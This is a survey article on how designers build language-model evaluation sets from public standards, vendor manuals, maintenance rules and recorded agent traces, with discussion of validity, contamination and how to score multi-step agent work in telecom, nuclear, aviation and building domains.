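# Building evaluation sets for language models from operational records and expert review

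## What these evaluation sets are and why designers moved away from public standards

An evaluation set, which most of the field calls a benchmark, is a collection of test questions and tasks, with answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure a language model. Each question or task is an item, and each item has an answer key. The key may be a single letter, a reference answer in prose, a program that checks the output, or a rubric (a list of points that a good response must cover). The simplest scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only when the response is identical to the key. When many wordings would be correct, researchers often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the responses.

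In technical fields, designers have mostly written test items from public standards: specifications, textbooks and licensing exams that anyone can read. Some now use records from real work, called operational records, such as trouble tickets, incident reports, equipment readings and configuration files. Companies have also begun to run agents, which are language models that act in several steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Every agent run can leave a trace, a log of its inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs in order, and designers can also draw test items from these traces. Domain experts, such as network engineers or physicians, then check the items and their answer keys. Designers hope these sets give a better idea of how a model would do on the job.

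### Two telecom sets written from public documents

Mobile networks follow public specifications, especially those of 3GPP, the international body that defines 4G and 5G. *TeleQnA* (Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test models on this material. It contains 10,000 multiple-choice items drawn from about 25,000 pages of open-access text. Only 3,000 of the items come from standards material, with 2,000 based on technical specifications and 1,000 on overviews of standards. Another 6,500 come from research literature and 500 from a lexicon of telecom terms.

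The team judged it infeasible for human experts to write so many items across so many subfields, so they used two instances of GPT-3.5. The generator received a passage and wrote questions with options, a key and a reason for the key. The validator received the same passage and each question without its key, and the team kept the question only if the validator picked the keyed option. They shuffled the options, because GPT-3.5 tended to put the right answer first, and discarded questions that referred to a figure. A telecom expert reviewed each remaining question, and a second round of human review removed near-duplicates. One question from the specifications is about the size of a signalling buffer in a handset. The key is 45 KB, and the wrong options include 45 MB and 45 GB.

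GPT-4 answered 74.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 67.3%. Thirty working professionals, who answered short surveys from memory, averaged 64.9%. Both models and the professionals did worse on the technical specifications, where GPT-4 scored 64.8% and the professionals 56.3%. When Maatouk and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the closest passages from the specifications with each question, its accuracy on this part rose by 22.5% in relative terms, enough to match GPT-4. Much of the difficulty therefore came from not having the text. Engineers can consult the text at work, so the comparison with professionals answering from memory is weak evidence of who would do the job better.

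In *ORAN-Bench-13K*, Gajjar and Shah (2024) applied much the same method to Open RAN, an effort to build the radio part of a mobile network from interchangeable parts by different vendors. They cut 116 specifications, totaling 2.53 million words, into overlapping chunks of 1,536 characters. One instance of Google's Gemini 1.5 wrote a question for each chunk, a second tried to answer it from the chunk, and a third sorted the questions that passed this check by difficulty. This produced 13,952 items, with 1,139 labeled easy, 9,570 intermediate and 3,243 difficult. One easy question is which protocol connects the O-DU to the O-RU, two units of the radio network, and the correct answer is FH-eCPRI.

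No human reviewer appears in that pipeline, though one might have helped. Mistral-7B, a small open model, did better on the difficult items than on the intermediate ones, both with and without retrieved text, so the labels may not reflect real difficulty. Both pipelines also keep an item only if a model can find the answer in a single passage. This helps keep the answer keys reliable, but it also tends to exclude questions that an engineer would need two documents or a check of the network to answer.

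Scores have risen since. The GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators, has made TeleQnA part of a shared test suite, and *OTel* (Tavakkoli, Diamos and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results from the suite's leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.2% on TeleQnA and 86.0% on the Open RAN questions. An 8.3-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on telecom material scored 91.2% and 94.1%. The other nine models in the top ten all scored between 81.9% and 85.2% on TeleQnA, but between 46% and 86% on TeleLogs, an evaluation set on finding the causes of faults in 5G networks. Standard errors on TeleLogs run to about five points, far too little to explain that spread, so the models differ greatly at fault-finding even though their TeleQnA scores barely show it.

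### A licensing exam as an evaluation set

Nuclear power's licensing exams are a ready-made source of test items. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used the Generic Fundamentals Examination, a multiple-choice test with four options per question that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave to would-be reactor operators until 2021. They used every exam from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurized water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors, for a total of 697 scored items. They also kept the NRC's passing mark of 80% on each exam, with no rounding up.

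Gemma 4 31B, an open model that can run on one workstation, answered 51.9% of the questions correctly and passed none of the fourteen papers. After the team trained it on worked solutions to other questions from the NRC's question bank and gave it passages from government handbooks at test time, it answered 79.8% correctly and passed eight. Scoring by paper changed the comparison between reactor types. Across all questions, the model scored slightly higher on pressurized water reactors (80.2% against 79.3%), but it passed only three of those papers and five of the others.

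Hwang and colleagues recommend such a model as an aid that finds references and cross-checks reasoning for a licensed operator. They say the results do not show that it is ready to act autonomously in a control room. The exam does not cover technical specifications, emergency procedures or the regulations of a particular site, and a human candidate must also pass a site-specific written exam and an operating test.

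### Why designers use public documents

One good reason to start from public text is that the resulting evaluation set can be shared. Tavakkoli and colleagues derived questions from sources that are free to download and released the questions under an open licence, so any group can rerun the test or dispute it.

Public sources also carry authority. Equipment from different vendors works together because the vendors follow the same specifications, and a question about what a specification requires has an official answer. A regulator's exam also has an existing pass mark, so nobody has to invent one to test a model. Hwang and colleagues emphasize that they took the exam papers, the threshold and the unit of assessment from the NRC, which left them fewer choices that could bias the result.

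Public standards also keep answer keys stable. 3GPP issues its specifications in numbered releases, and TeleQnA questions on those specifications include the release number, so an answer that was correct for Release 17 stays correct after later releases come out. If a model's answer disagrees with the key, an outsider can open the specification and see which of them is wrong, but nobody outside the company can check an answer against a fault ticket from a private network.

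These advantages help explain why the field became so uniform. *MM-Telco* (Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) listed five earlier telecom datasets, all of which drew on 3GPP text, as did the new dataset it presented.

### The case against relying on them

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TeleCom-Bench*, argue that sets of this kind cannot show whether a model is fit for industrial use. They work at ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment, and their main objection concerns product knowledge. A 3GPP specification defines how a base station must interact with the rest of the network. It does not specify which command clears an alarm on a given vendor's base station or what the engineer should check afterwards. That information is in vendor manuals and in procedures that engineers have tried in the field, so a model could answer questions about the specifications correctly and still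 fail to give the right command.

Xiao and colleagues also object that existing sets test skills in isolation. One covers telecom mathematics and another the reading of tables, but a model that does well on each may still be unable to combine them. In real work, an engineer handling a fault follows a sequence of steps. The engineer has to understand the request, identify the equipment concerned, verify that the event happened, choose tools, diagnose the cause and write a repair plan, and an early mistake spoils the later steps. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few recent sets, including TeleLogs, cover operational tasks, but they find none that covers the full sequence.

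Two of their own items show the contrast. One is a single-choice question whose five options are network interfaces, each with a description of what it carries. For example, N2 carries control signalling between the 5G base station and the core function that manages access, N3 carries user data, and N26 links the 5G core to the 4G core. The published architecture defines what each interface does, regardless of who built the equipment.

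In the other item, a 5G base station raises an alarm that a "super cell" is out of service. The prompt includes a note to run a command that clears IQ fragments, leftovers that block the allocation of resources for radio signal data. It also lists 23 tools with their functions and parameters, including a board reset, a licence check, an alarm recovery check and a tool that calls a human. The model has to write a repair plan using those tools. The standard answer has three steps: run the fragment clean-up, check whether the alarm has cleared, and notify a person to handle it.

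A model could not get that answer from a 3GPP document, because the tools belong to one vendor's maintenance system. But the prompt already names the remedy, so the item only measures whether a model can turn advice into a valid procedure, not whether it can find the fault. The model also only writes the plan and does not carry it out on a base station.

ZTE has an interest in this argument because it owns the kind of manuals it says others neglect. Still, the GSMA came to a compatible view from its own test suite. On TeleYAML, which tests whether models can turn an operator's intentions into network configuration, the GSMA saw a gap between models' proficiency with language and their grasp of configuration logic.

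In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis*, Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from 100 questions drawn from TeleQnA and ORAN-Bench-13K. Three small commercial models answered in their own words, and three LLM judges graded them. The models scored between 47% and 56% on these questions but between 90% and 98% on 100 fault scenarios based on operational logs, so weak recall of the specifications went together with strong diagnosis. Xiao and colleagues found their sharpest drop at a later stage, where models had to write executable repair steps, which free-text diagnosis does not test. The two studies differ on where models are weak, but both are evidence against using a specification score as a stand-in for operational skill, since a low score may mislead a network operator as badly as a high one.

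ZTE's team also kept questions on the standards in TeleCom-Bench. About two fifths of the benchmark's 22,678 items cover general theory, 5G architecture and 3GPP protocols. The rest cover vendor products and tasks taken from the traces of agents working in live networks.

### Kinds of validity, and how often designers attend to them

Psychologists who design tests would call this a dispute about validity. Construct validity is how well a score supports the claim people make with it, such as using a TeleQnA score to claim that a model "knows telecommunications". Content validity is how well the items represent the work that the score is supposed to be about. The reactor exam has good content validity for engineering fundamentals but poor content validity for running a particular plant. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a later outcome, such as a model's behaviour in deployment.

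The objections about manuals and workflows concern content validity, or how well a set covers the work it is meant to test. Better coverage does not establish that a set's scores predict how models perform in use. None of the telecom and reactor studies above tested this by following models into use and comparing their performance with their scores.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how designers across the field handle these questions. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new evaluation set or substantially changed an old one. For each article, they recorded what the set was meant to measure, where the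 items came from, how the scoring worked and what the article claimed.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (among those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes items from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Picks items only from data that were easy to get | 12.3% |
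| Scores by exact match alone | 40.7% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Almost every article had at least one weakness. The individual percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers independently read only 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also excluded specialist venues and sets that companies release without peer review. TeleQnA appeared in a networking magazine and ORAN-Bench-13K at a communications conference, so neither could have been among the 445 articles, and the figures apply to telecom sets only by analogy.

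Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they are measuring and keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score. They should choose items that represent the whole range of the task and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should prepare for contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. They should also compare models with proper statistics, study the errors that models make, and argue explicitly that the set measures what they say it does.

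The advice on choosing items is most relevant to the move away from public standards. Maatouk and colleagues drew specifications uniformly from several standards bodies to avoid bias. But a fair sample of specifications represents only what committees have written down. It does not show how often engineers need a given clause or how much harm follows from getting it wrong, whereas tickets, alarms and traces at least come from engineers' work.

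## Writing test items from vendor manuals and field procedures

Most of TeleCom-Bench, the ZTE benchmark, comes from documents. Xiao and colleagues turned 1.52 terabytes of raw material into 17,442 questions and took the remaining items from agent traces. Some of the material was public, such as 3GPP specifications, internet standards, textbooks, patents and exam banks. The rest was about products and included user manuals, tool manuals, diagnostic checklists, field fault reports and data from a customer support system.

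### From raw files to questions

The team converted all the files, which included PDFs, Word documents and CHM files (an old Windows help format), to Markdown, a simple text format. For PDFs full of diagrams, they used character recognition with a vision model. A multimodal model described some figures, and the team kept others as images with captions.

They then standardized the style of units and mathematical notation and deleted page headers and copyright notices. To find duplicates, they compared checksums, which match only when two files are identical, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Finally, they split each document where the subject changed and tagged the pieces with their topic, language, licence and several measures of quality. Where a procedure is split matters, because a repair step separated from its precondition can lead to a question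 with a wrong answer.

Next, a language model extracted the content, with a different method for each type of document.

| Type of document | What the language model produces |
|---|---|
| Technical standards | Values for a template written by experts, with fields such as protocol name, frequency band and signalling procedure |
| Equipment manuals and configuration guides | Nested records that show which parts and parameters belong to which component |
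| Research papers | A theme and key concepts, then questions that need analysis or comparison, then answers with evidence from the text |
| Mixed technical documents | A question and answer that combine two documents on the same subject, such as one on theory and one on engineering practice |

With the template for standards, the model only fills in blanks, so it has little room to invent content. The method for mixed documents is not limited to single passages, as TeleQnA and ORAN-Bench-13K are.

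Xiao and colleagues report how much material they started with and how many questions they ended with, but they give no counts for the steps in between, so it is hard to judge how many bad questions the filters caught.

### Equipment trees and fault chains

For the product material, the team built a knowledge graph, which is a network of things joined by labelled relations. A node might be a network interface or a performance indicator, and a relation might be "causes". The graph includes an equipment tree, which links each device to its attributes, such as frequency band and power, and then to the places it suits, such as high-speed railways or busy city areas. It also includes a fault chain, which links a symptom to an intermediate mechanism, a root cause and a solution.

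A program then selects connected parts of the graph, and a language model writes a question and answer from each part. A single relation gives a factual question, a path gives a question that needs several steps of reasoning, and a larger cluster gives a question about how its facts fit together. The program records which nodes and relations it has used so no two questions come from the same part. A correction step then retrieves the surrounding part of the graph, adds missing conditions to the draft and removes details the graph does not support.

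The wrong options also come from the graph. For a fault question, the program searches neighbouring fault chains for causes that are technically plausible but do not explain this fault. For an equipment question, it changes a value, reverses the order of steps or gives one device's function to another. However, Xiao and colleagues list all 8,173 product questions as open-ended and only the 9,269 theory questions as multiple-choice, so it is unclear how many finished items use these options.

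The "super cell" alarm described earlier shows how the method works. Xiao and colleagues do not print a fault chain for it, but their item contains all four links:

- **Symptom:** a 5G base station reports that a super cell is out of service.
- **Mechanism:** the station cannot allocate resources for IQ data, the digital form of the radio signal.
- **Root cause:** leftover IQ fragments are taking up those resources.
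- **Solution:** clear the fragments, then check whether the alarm has stopped.

A model could use the last two links alone to write a factual question about which command clears IQ fragments. It could use the whole chain to write a harder question, such as "A 5G base station reports that a super cell is out of service, and it cannot allocate resources for IQ data. What is the most likely cause?" The correct answer is leftover IQ fragments. The tool library in the same item includes a licence check, a check for manually blocked cells and a repair for an unavailable system clock, so neighbouring chains could supply an invalid licence, a manual block and a clock failure as wrong options.

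Any of these could put a cell out of service. The question has one right answer only because it includes the failed allocation. Without that detail, an engineer could defend several options. Close distractors make a question harder, but they also increase the chance that careless wording leaves it with two right answers.

### Testing whether an agent follows a procedure

A model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still break the rule when it acts. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns manuals into tests of what agents do. The method needs a manual and a tool schema, which lists the tools an agent can call and the inputs each one takes. The paper's main example is a company's procedure for buying hardware. An employee should get an item from the warehouse if it is in stock, and otherwise must check an old ordering portal before creating a purchase order.

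A program splits the manual into sections, and a language model identifies the references between them. The program then picks a group of sections, favoring those it has used least. Larger or more scattered groups tend to produce harder tasks. GPT-5.4 uses each group to write a task with concrete details, such as a request for a particular Dell monitor that is in stock.

The model also writes checks that a program can apply to the agent's trace, so grading the run does not require a language model. In the monitor task, the agent must check the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker, and it must not create a purchase order. If *t*ᵢ is the tool that the agent calls at step *i*, the first check passes when *t*ᵢ = check_inventory and *t*ⱼ = assign_warehouse_picker for some *i* < *j*.

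The checks may be wrong, so the model separately writes a "world model" from the same sections, listing the conditions that must hold before each tool call and the changes that follow it. For example, an agent may assign a warehouse worker only if the item is in stock. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then searches for a trace of up to 16 steps that passes every check but breaks a condition in the world model. If the ban on purchase orders were missing from the checks, Z3 could find a trace in which the agent gets the monitor from the warehouse and also orders a new one.

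When Z3 finds such a conflict, a language model decides whether the error is in the checks or the world model and proposes a fix. Z3 then searches again, for up to five rounds. It also searches for traces that the world model allows but a single check rejects, since that check may be too strict.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 candidate tests in six domains. Automatic validation accepted 297, and the team removed 12 of those by hand, leaving 285. The sources include a cabin-safety handbook of 16,644 words, customer-service policies from an earlier benchmark, a synthetic manual and a fan-written guide to a video game. The team read all the accepted tests and found none in which the checks and the world model shared an invented rule.

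That is reassuring, because Z3 only compares two readings of the manual by the same language model and cannot check either against the manual itself. But the team did not review the 406 tests that failed validation. Ambiguous or complicated rules are probably more common among these tests, so the final set may mostly cover the clearer parts of each manual.

For *CXBENCH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started instead from regulations on customer service. They extracted 55 obligations and merged duplicates to get 53 rule cards. Each card contains the legal source, the required behaviour, the evidence to look for in a trace and a way to check it. The team used institutions' procedures as a guide to how each obligation fits into a normal workflow. They then wrote 120 tasks with help from a language model, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government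 benefits.

One card comes from Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments. If a customer reports an error by phone and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must tell the customer so during the call and give an address for the letter. To make the timing checkable, Yu and colleagues require the agent to give this notice before it asks the customer to approve a draft of the dispute. They added the approval step as a safeguard, and it is not part of the regulation.

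Seven models attempted all 120 tasks, using synthetic business records and a simulated customer. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but only 13.8% of runs both reached the right outcome and followed the required process. A test that checked only the final records would have missed most of the failures. However, in 329 of the 466 runs with a right outcome but a failed process, only an LLM judge rejected the run, so the 13.8% figure depends heavily on that judge.

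Rules added by a benchmark's designers can also change the result. In the main experiment, software submitted each dispute after the customer approved it. When GPT-5.4 had to submit disputes itself, the share of runs that passed both tests fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks specific to submission, the share rose to 18.3%, so almost all of the drop came from the benchmark's own controls rather than the other legal and procedural duties.

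### Questions from maintenance rules and fault histories

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 118 rules that engineers had written for equipment such as air handling units, chillers and boilers. Each rule combines a condition on sensor readings, such as a temperature staying above 80°F for two hours, with a list of things to inspect or repair.

A program, not a language model, writes these questions. It first rewrites each rule as a list of separate situations. If a rule applies when "(A or B) and C" is true, the program produces one situation with A and C and another with B and C. It then fills in a question template, using one of the rule's actions as the right answer and actions from other rules as wrong options. In some questions, the model instead has to find the action that does not belong. The 118 rules produced 6,690 questions.

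The program takes wrong options from the 25 rules least similar to the original, whereas the ZTE method looks for close neighbours. Choosing dissimilar rules makes it less likely that a wrong option is actually right, but it can also make the wrong options easier to rule out. The best model's average score across equipment types fell from 73.6% with four options to 59.8% with ten. A simple program that chose the option closest in meaning to the question scored 38.9% on the harder version, higher than 14 of the 29 language models.

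De Silva and colleagues also tested whether models' answers depended on the conditions. They reversed the comparisons in each rule, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "None of the above" as an option. The original action was no longer correct, but Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the main test, still chose it 63% of the time. A right answer on the original question is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned about the readings.

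Writing many questions from one rule also adds little information beyond the first few. The 5,180 questions about choosing the right action average about 44 per rule, and answers to questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.896. The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per rule and *ρ* is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 43 × 0.896, or about 40, so the 5,180 questions are worth only about 130 independent ones. At that sample size, De Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between the four leading models. Xiao and colleagues avoid reusing the same parts of their graph, but they do not report a similar calculation, so the effective size of TeleCom-Bench is unknown.

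In *CAMB*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) built an aircraft maintenance benchmark from textbooks, exam questions, the fault isolation and troubleshooting manuals that mechanics use, and real fault cases. It includes 7,969 multiple-choice questions, along with tasks such as matching a fault to the right manual entry.

They also made 50 fault trees from past repairs of Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 aircraft. A language model extracted each tree from the case history, and people corrected the tree. Each tree has the observed fault at the top, possible causes below it, and the root cause at the end of a branch. The tested model receives the history up to a certain point and suggests at most five likely next causes.

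### When a language model writes the question and the answer

All these projects except DiagnosticIQ used a language model to write or extract at least some of their test material. If the model misreads a manual, the question and its answer key can both be wrong in the same way. Checking them against the knowledge graph does not catch the mistake if the graph contains it too.

For *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-Plus write 48,604 questions and answers from public standards, papers and textbooks on seven industries. Automated checks removed 3,100 questions. Human reviewers then removed another 2,222, of which 1,477 had faults such as ambiguity or gaps in the reasoning. In total, about one question in nine was removed, and the automated checks had missed a large share of these. The counts don't show how reliable the human reviewers were.

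A model might also write questions that suit other models from its own family. To test this, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 more questions from the same kinds of passages and gave both sets to 12 models. Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on Qwen's questions than on Claude's, while the other models scored 0.5 points higher. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two sets ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.79). This is mild evidence against favouritism, but it does not show whether the answers were correct.

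### Prescribed work and actual work

A manual describes prescribed work, meaning how the vendor or employer expects people to do a job. Actual work can differ, as when engineers skip a check that rarely helps or work around a missing spare part. Some of these departures are mistakes and others are good judgment.

Whether this matters depends on what the test is for. Anand and colleagues test whether an agent follows a manual, so the manual is the right standard. But if a test is meant to measure skill at fixing faults, an answer key taken from the manual could penalize a model for taking a sound shortcut.

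None of these studies measured how far practice differs from the manuals. The closest evidence is in the aircraft cases. In one, a crew reported that their weather radar showed storms in clear skies. Mechanics replaced the control panel and the transceiver, but the fault came back. They then found burn marks where the antenna meets its drive unit and replaced both parts. Nine days after the first report, the radar failed with a different error. When the mechanics moved the transceiver to another aircraft, the fault moved with it, so they replaced the transceiver again. The later analysis found that the control panel and transceiver had been working when the crew first reported the fault.

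An answer key copied from this history would include two unnecessary replacements, so the work mechanics actually did is not always a better standard than the manual. Because a fault can have several valid lines of diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues try to include all the potential causes in each tree, not only those that mechanics investigated.

Nine engineering practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of the DiagnosticIQ questions, which are based on maintenance rules. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the test requires specialist knowledge beyond ordinary operating experience. That may be right, but the score alone can't establish it, because some practitioners may have chosen actions that work in practice but aren't listed in the rules.

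A test can allow for different methods by treating the written procedure as a guide. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) collected 351,162 procedures from public web pages and used 7,000 of them as a test. An LLM judge compares a model's steps with the original but is meant to fail them only if a mistake would prevent the user from reaching the goal, so a different but workable order of steps should pass. In one task, about selling a share of an apartment, a model failed because it left out the 30 days that co-owners have to make an offer. For a vendor's procedure, the judge would need to identify which steps are essential, and a manual does not always make that clear.

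### Testing with and without the manual

In a closed-book test, the model has to answer from memory, while in an open-book test it can consult the relevant documents. The difference is especially important for private manuals, because a low closed-book score may only show that the model never saw the manual in training.

One of the aircraft questions, for instance, is about where a power control component called 1VE is. A mechanic would look this up, and so could an AI system with access to the manual. Xiao and colleagues may well be right that public models lack knowledge of private product documents, but for the same reason, an operator cannot infer from this how well a model would do with those documents available. One of their sample product questions comes with a passage of reference text, but they do not say whether the tested models saw it. Access to the text could matter a great deal,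 as it did for GPT-3.5 on TeleQnA.

Some designers remove questions that depend too much on the source. Wang and colleagues excluded 745 questions after two experts checked for ones that a person could answer only with the original document. Questions about specific values were still the hardest type of factual recall question. In a smaller multiple-choice test, models averaged 53.8% on these, compared with at least 64.1% on every type of comprehension and reasoning question.

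Training on the source documents helps a model less on some tasks than on others. When Chang and colleagues deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter model heavily on the documents behind their test, its score rose by only about three points. But they had filtered out procedures that depended on specific named entities or a software interface. Vendor manuals are full of such procedures, so training on them would probably help much more with a question about a particular command.

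Models can also fail to follow a manual they have been given. Anand and colleagues gave agents the manual with each task, and none of the six models they tested reached a very high level of compliance. About 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a missing tool call, and weaker models often changed a record before looking anything up.

Designers could learn more by running the same questions with and without the source text. The gap between the two scores would show how much of the difficulty comes from not having the text. The open-book score would usually be more relevant to deployment, provided the system has to find the right page itself, as it would in real use.

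### Moving to another vendor's equipment

Product knowledge may not transfer between vendors. The command that clears IQ fragments belongs to ZTE's system, and another vendor's base station might use a different command or might not have this fault. Xiao and colleagues do not test whether a model that does well on their product questions also does well on another vendor's.

The aircraft results show how much scores can vary with equipment. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, the best model overall, answered 82.5% of questions on A320 mechanical systems correctly but only 54.4% of those on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. No model reached 60% on the Hawker. The Hawker questions may be harder, but the model's overall score of 68.9% is still a poor estimate of its accuracy on either aircraft.

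Training a model on one type of equipment may also improve its accuracy on others. De Silva and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions about air handling units, and its accuracy on other equipment rose from 44.5% to 61.8%. Some of this gain may come from learning the format, since all the questions use the same templates. In a separate test, removing the short description of the equipment from each question reduced accuracy by 8.6% to 10.2% across three models. The models therefore use details about the equipment, so an operator with base stations from two vendors would need questions about both.

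## Turning recorded agent workflows and machine logs into test items

The other 5,236 items in TeleCom-Bench come from recorded agent workflows rather than documents. ZTE had agents solve live problems in commercial mobile networks, kept the traces of successful runs, and split them into questions. These items are closer to an engineer's work than questions about a manual, but how the team selected and split the traces limits what can be concluded from the scores.

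### From a live network to six tasks

Xiao and colleagues started with three kinds of data from the systems that operators use to manage their equipment. Performance data records service quality every 15 minutes. Configuration data describes the layout and settings of the network at a given moment. Fault data lists alarms and other abnormal events. The team aligned all three by time, so an agent looking into a drop in speed could also see the settings and alarms from that moment.

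Agents built for network work then tried to solve real problems. The team recorded each stage's input, reasoning and action, and turned the stages into six kinds of task.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition | Decide what kind of job a request is | 2,174 |
| Entity extraction | Pick out the place, equipment and time in a request | 365 |
| Event verification | Check network data to see whether an event really happened | 146 |
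| Tool invocation | Choose tools, their order and their inputs | 585 |
| Root cause diagnosis | Work out the cause from alarms and measurements | 983 |
| Solution generation | Write a repair plan | 983 |

In one entity extraction item, a user asks to improve the performance of the cells near the Zhangjiang metro entrance, which are heavily loaded in the early morning. The answer key is a short record with the place ("Zhangjiang Metro Entrance") and the time ("early morning").

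The team also applied the agents' changes to the live network, under what they describe as strict safety guardrails. They compared measures such as users' data speed before and after each change, and kept a run only if the gain was statistically significant and the change did not trigger an alarm for degraded performance. Senior engineers then audited the remaining traces, clarified the descriptions of the reasoning and corrected logical flaws.

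Few answer keys have this kind of support, since most depend on a document or an expert's opinion. But a before-and-after comparison can mislead, because agents tend to work on cells that are doing badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Xiao and colleagues do not mention a comparison with similar cells left alone.

The field test is also better evidence for the final action than for the diagnosis. Resetting a board can clear an alarm even if the agent has misidentified the cause. The engineers' audit may have caught some of these cases, but Xiao and colleagues do not report how many traces the engineers corrected or how many runs failed the field test.

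### What the success filter removes

Sometimes the right decision is to leave the network alone. An agent might wait for planned maintenance to finish, refuse an unsafe request or pass an unclear fault to a person. These runs produce no change that the team could apply and measure, so they can't show a significant gain and are excluded.

A model that always acts therefore loses little on these items, but in a real network it could do harm, for example by resetting a working base station and cutting off its users. The filter also removes faults that the recorded agents could not fix, which may be the ones on which an operator most needs to compare new models.

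The standard answer for the "super cell" alarm ends in escalation (notifying a person), but only after a repair attempt. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many items, if any, have escalation or inaction as the whole answer. To include such cases, designers would need engineers to identify runs where holding back was right, because selecting runs by measured improvement will not find them.

### Whose habits the answer key contains

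Each answer key starts as a record of what the agent did, which engineers then correct. The field test shows that the agent's actions worked, but not that other actions would have failed.

In the "super cell" item, for example, the standard answer starts by clearing the leftover IQ fragments. One tested model instead planned to wait three minutes first to see whether the alarm would clear by itself, explaining that this would avoid unnecessary operations. It then planned the same clean-up and a second check. The plan left out the final step of notifying a person, which may be a real fault. But the initial check looks like reasonable caution, and because Xiao and colleagues score these tasks by exact match, that check alone would cause the plan to be marked wrong.

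A model may also do better if it resembles the agent that made the traces, for example if it prefers the same tools or orders checks the same way. Xiao and colleagues do not name the models behind their agents, so readers can't tell whether any of the eight tested models had this advantage.

### Scoring steps and scoring whole runs

When designers cut a trace into steps, they usually give the tested model a fixed, correct version of the earlier steps, called the prefix. The handling advice in the "super cell" prompt has a similar effect, because it gives a correct starting point even to a model that would have misdiagnosed the fault.

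Scoring each step separately helps find weak points. The tested models scored above 90% on recognizing requests, but the best model scored only about 31% on repair plans. Step scores do not show how often a model would finish a whole job, because its early mistakes are not carried into later steps.

Suppose a model gets each of six steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all six right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To reach 95% on the whole job, it would need about 99.1% on each step.

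Errors are rarely independent. If a model fails several steps on the same hard cases, more runs finish without a mistake than if the errors were independent. When a model scores 95% on each of six steps, those scores alone only establish that between 70% and 95% of runs have no mistakes. The share is 70% if no two errors fall in the same run, and 95% if the errors on every step fall in the same runs.

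Xiao and colleagues do not report a score for whole runs, and readers can't work one out from the published results. Multiplying the six task scores would not give the success rate for any actual job, because the tasks draw on separate collections. All the event verification items are about load imbalance in 4G networks, while the repair plans come from a fault management system.

A mistake also does not always ruin a run, because an agent may notice it and recover. Gajjar, Ojo and Shah (2026) tested this on telecom questions in *TeleResilienceBench*. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5 2B, multiple-choice questions and kept 818 that it got wrong. They then cut off its reasoning about halfway through on each question and asked eight other models to continue from there and choose an answer.

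The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached the right answer in 29.1% of cases, averaged over seven subjects. It repeated the original wrong answer in 25.7% and switched to a different wrong answer in 44.4%. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3.5 scored 16.9% with 4 billion parameters and 17.6% with 27 billion, while a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 27.5%.

These rates probably understate how well agents recover in practice. Gajjar and colleagues chose questions that a weak model had already failed, so some of the difficulty comes from the questions rather than the bad start. They also tested only fairly small open models, which had no tools to check the inherited reasoning. An agent on a real network could recheck the equipment. Still, the results give reason not to assume that models will correct their earlier mistakes.

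### Keeping the environment as well as the log

Designers can let a model work through the whole job and make its own mistakes, instead of supplying a correct prefix. The new model may request information that the recorded agent never requested, and a log of the old run will not contain it, so designers also have to keep some version of the environment.

*BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) turns sensor data from buildings into test items, and *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with faults in a cloud system. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses real cloud incidents but keeps only the written reports. TeleLogs, the 5G fault-finding set mentioned earlier, comes from *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025). Its data is synthetic, although people often cite it as an operational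 test.

| Evaluation set | What is real | What is injected or synthetic | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleCom-Bench workflow tasks | Network data and the measured effects of changes | Reasoning and answers written by agents, then edited by engineers | Answer one step from a fixed input |
| BTS-AgentBench | Sensor readings and equipment records | The user, the requests and the rules on data quality | Ask questions and look up readings, but not control the building |
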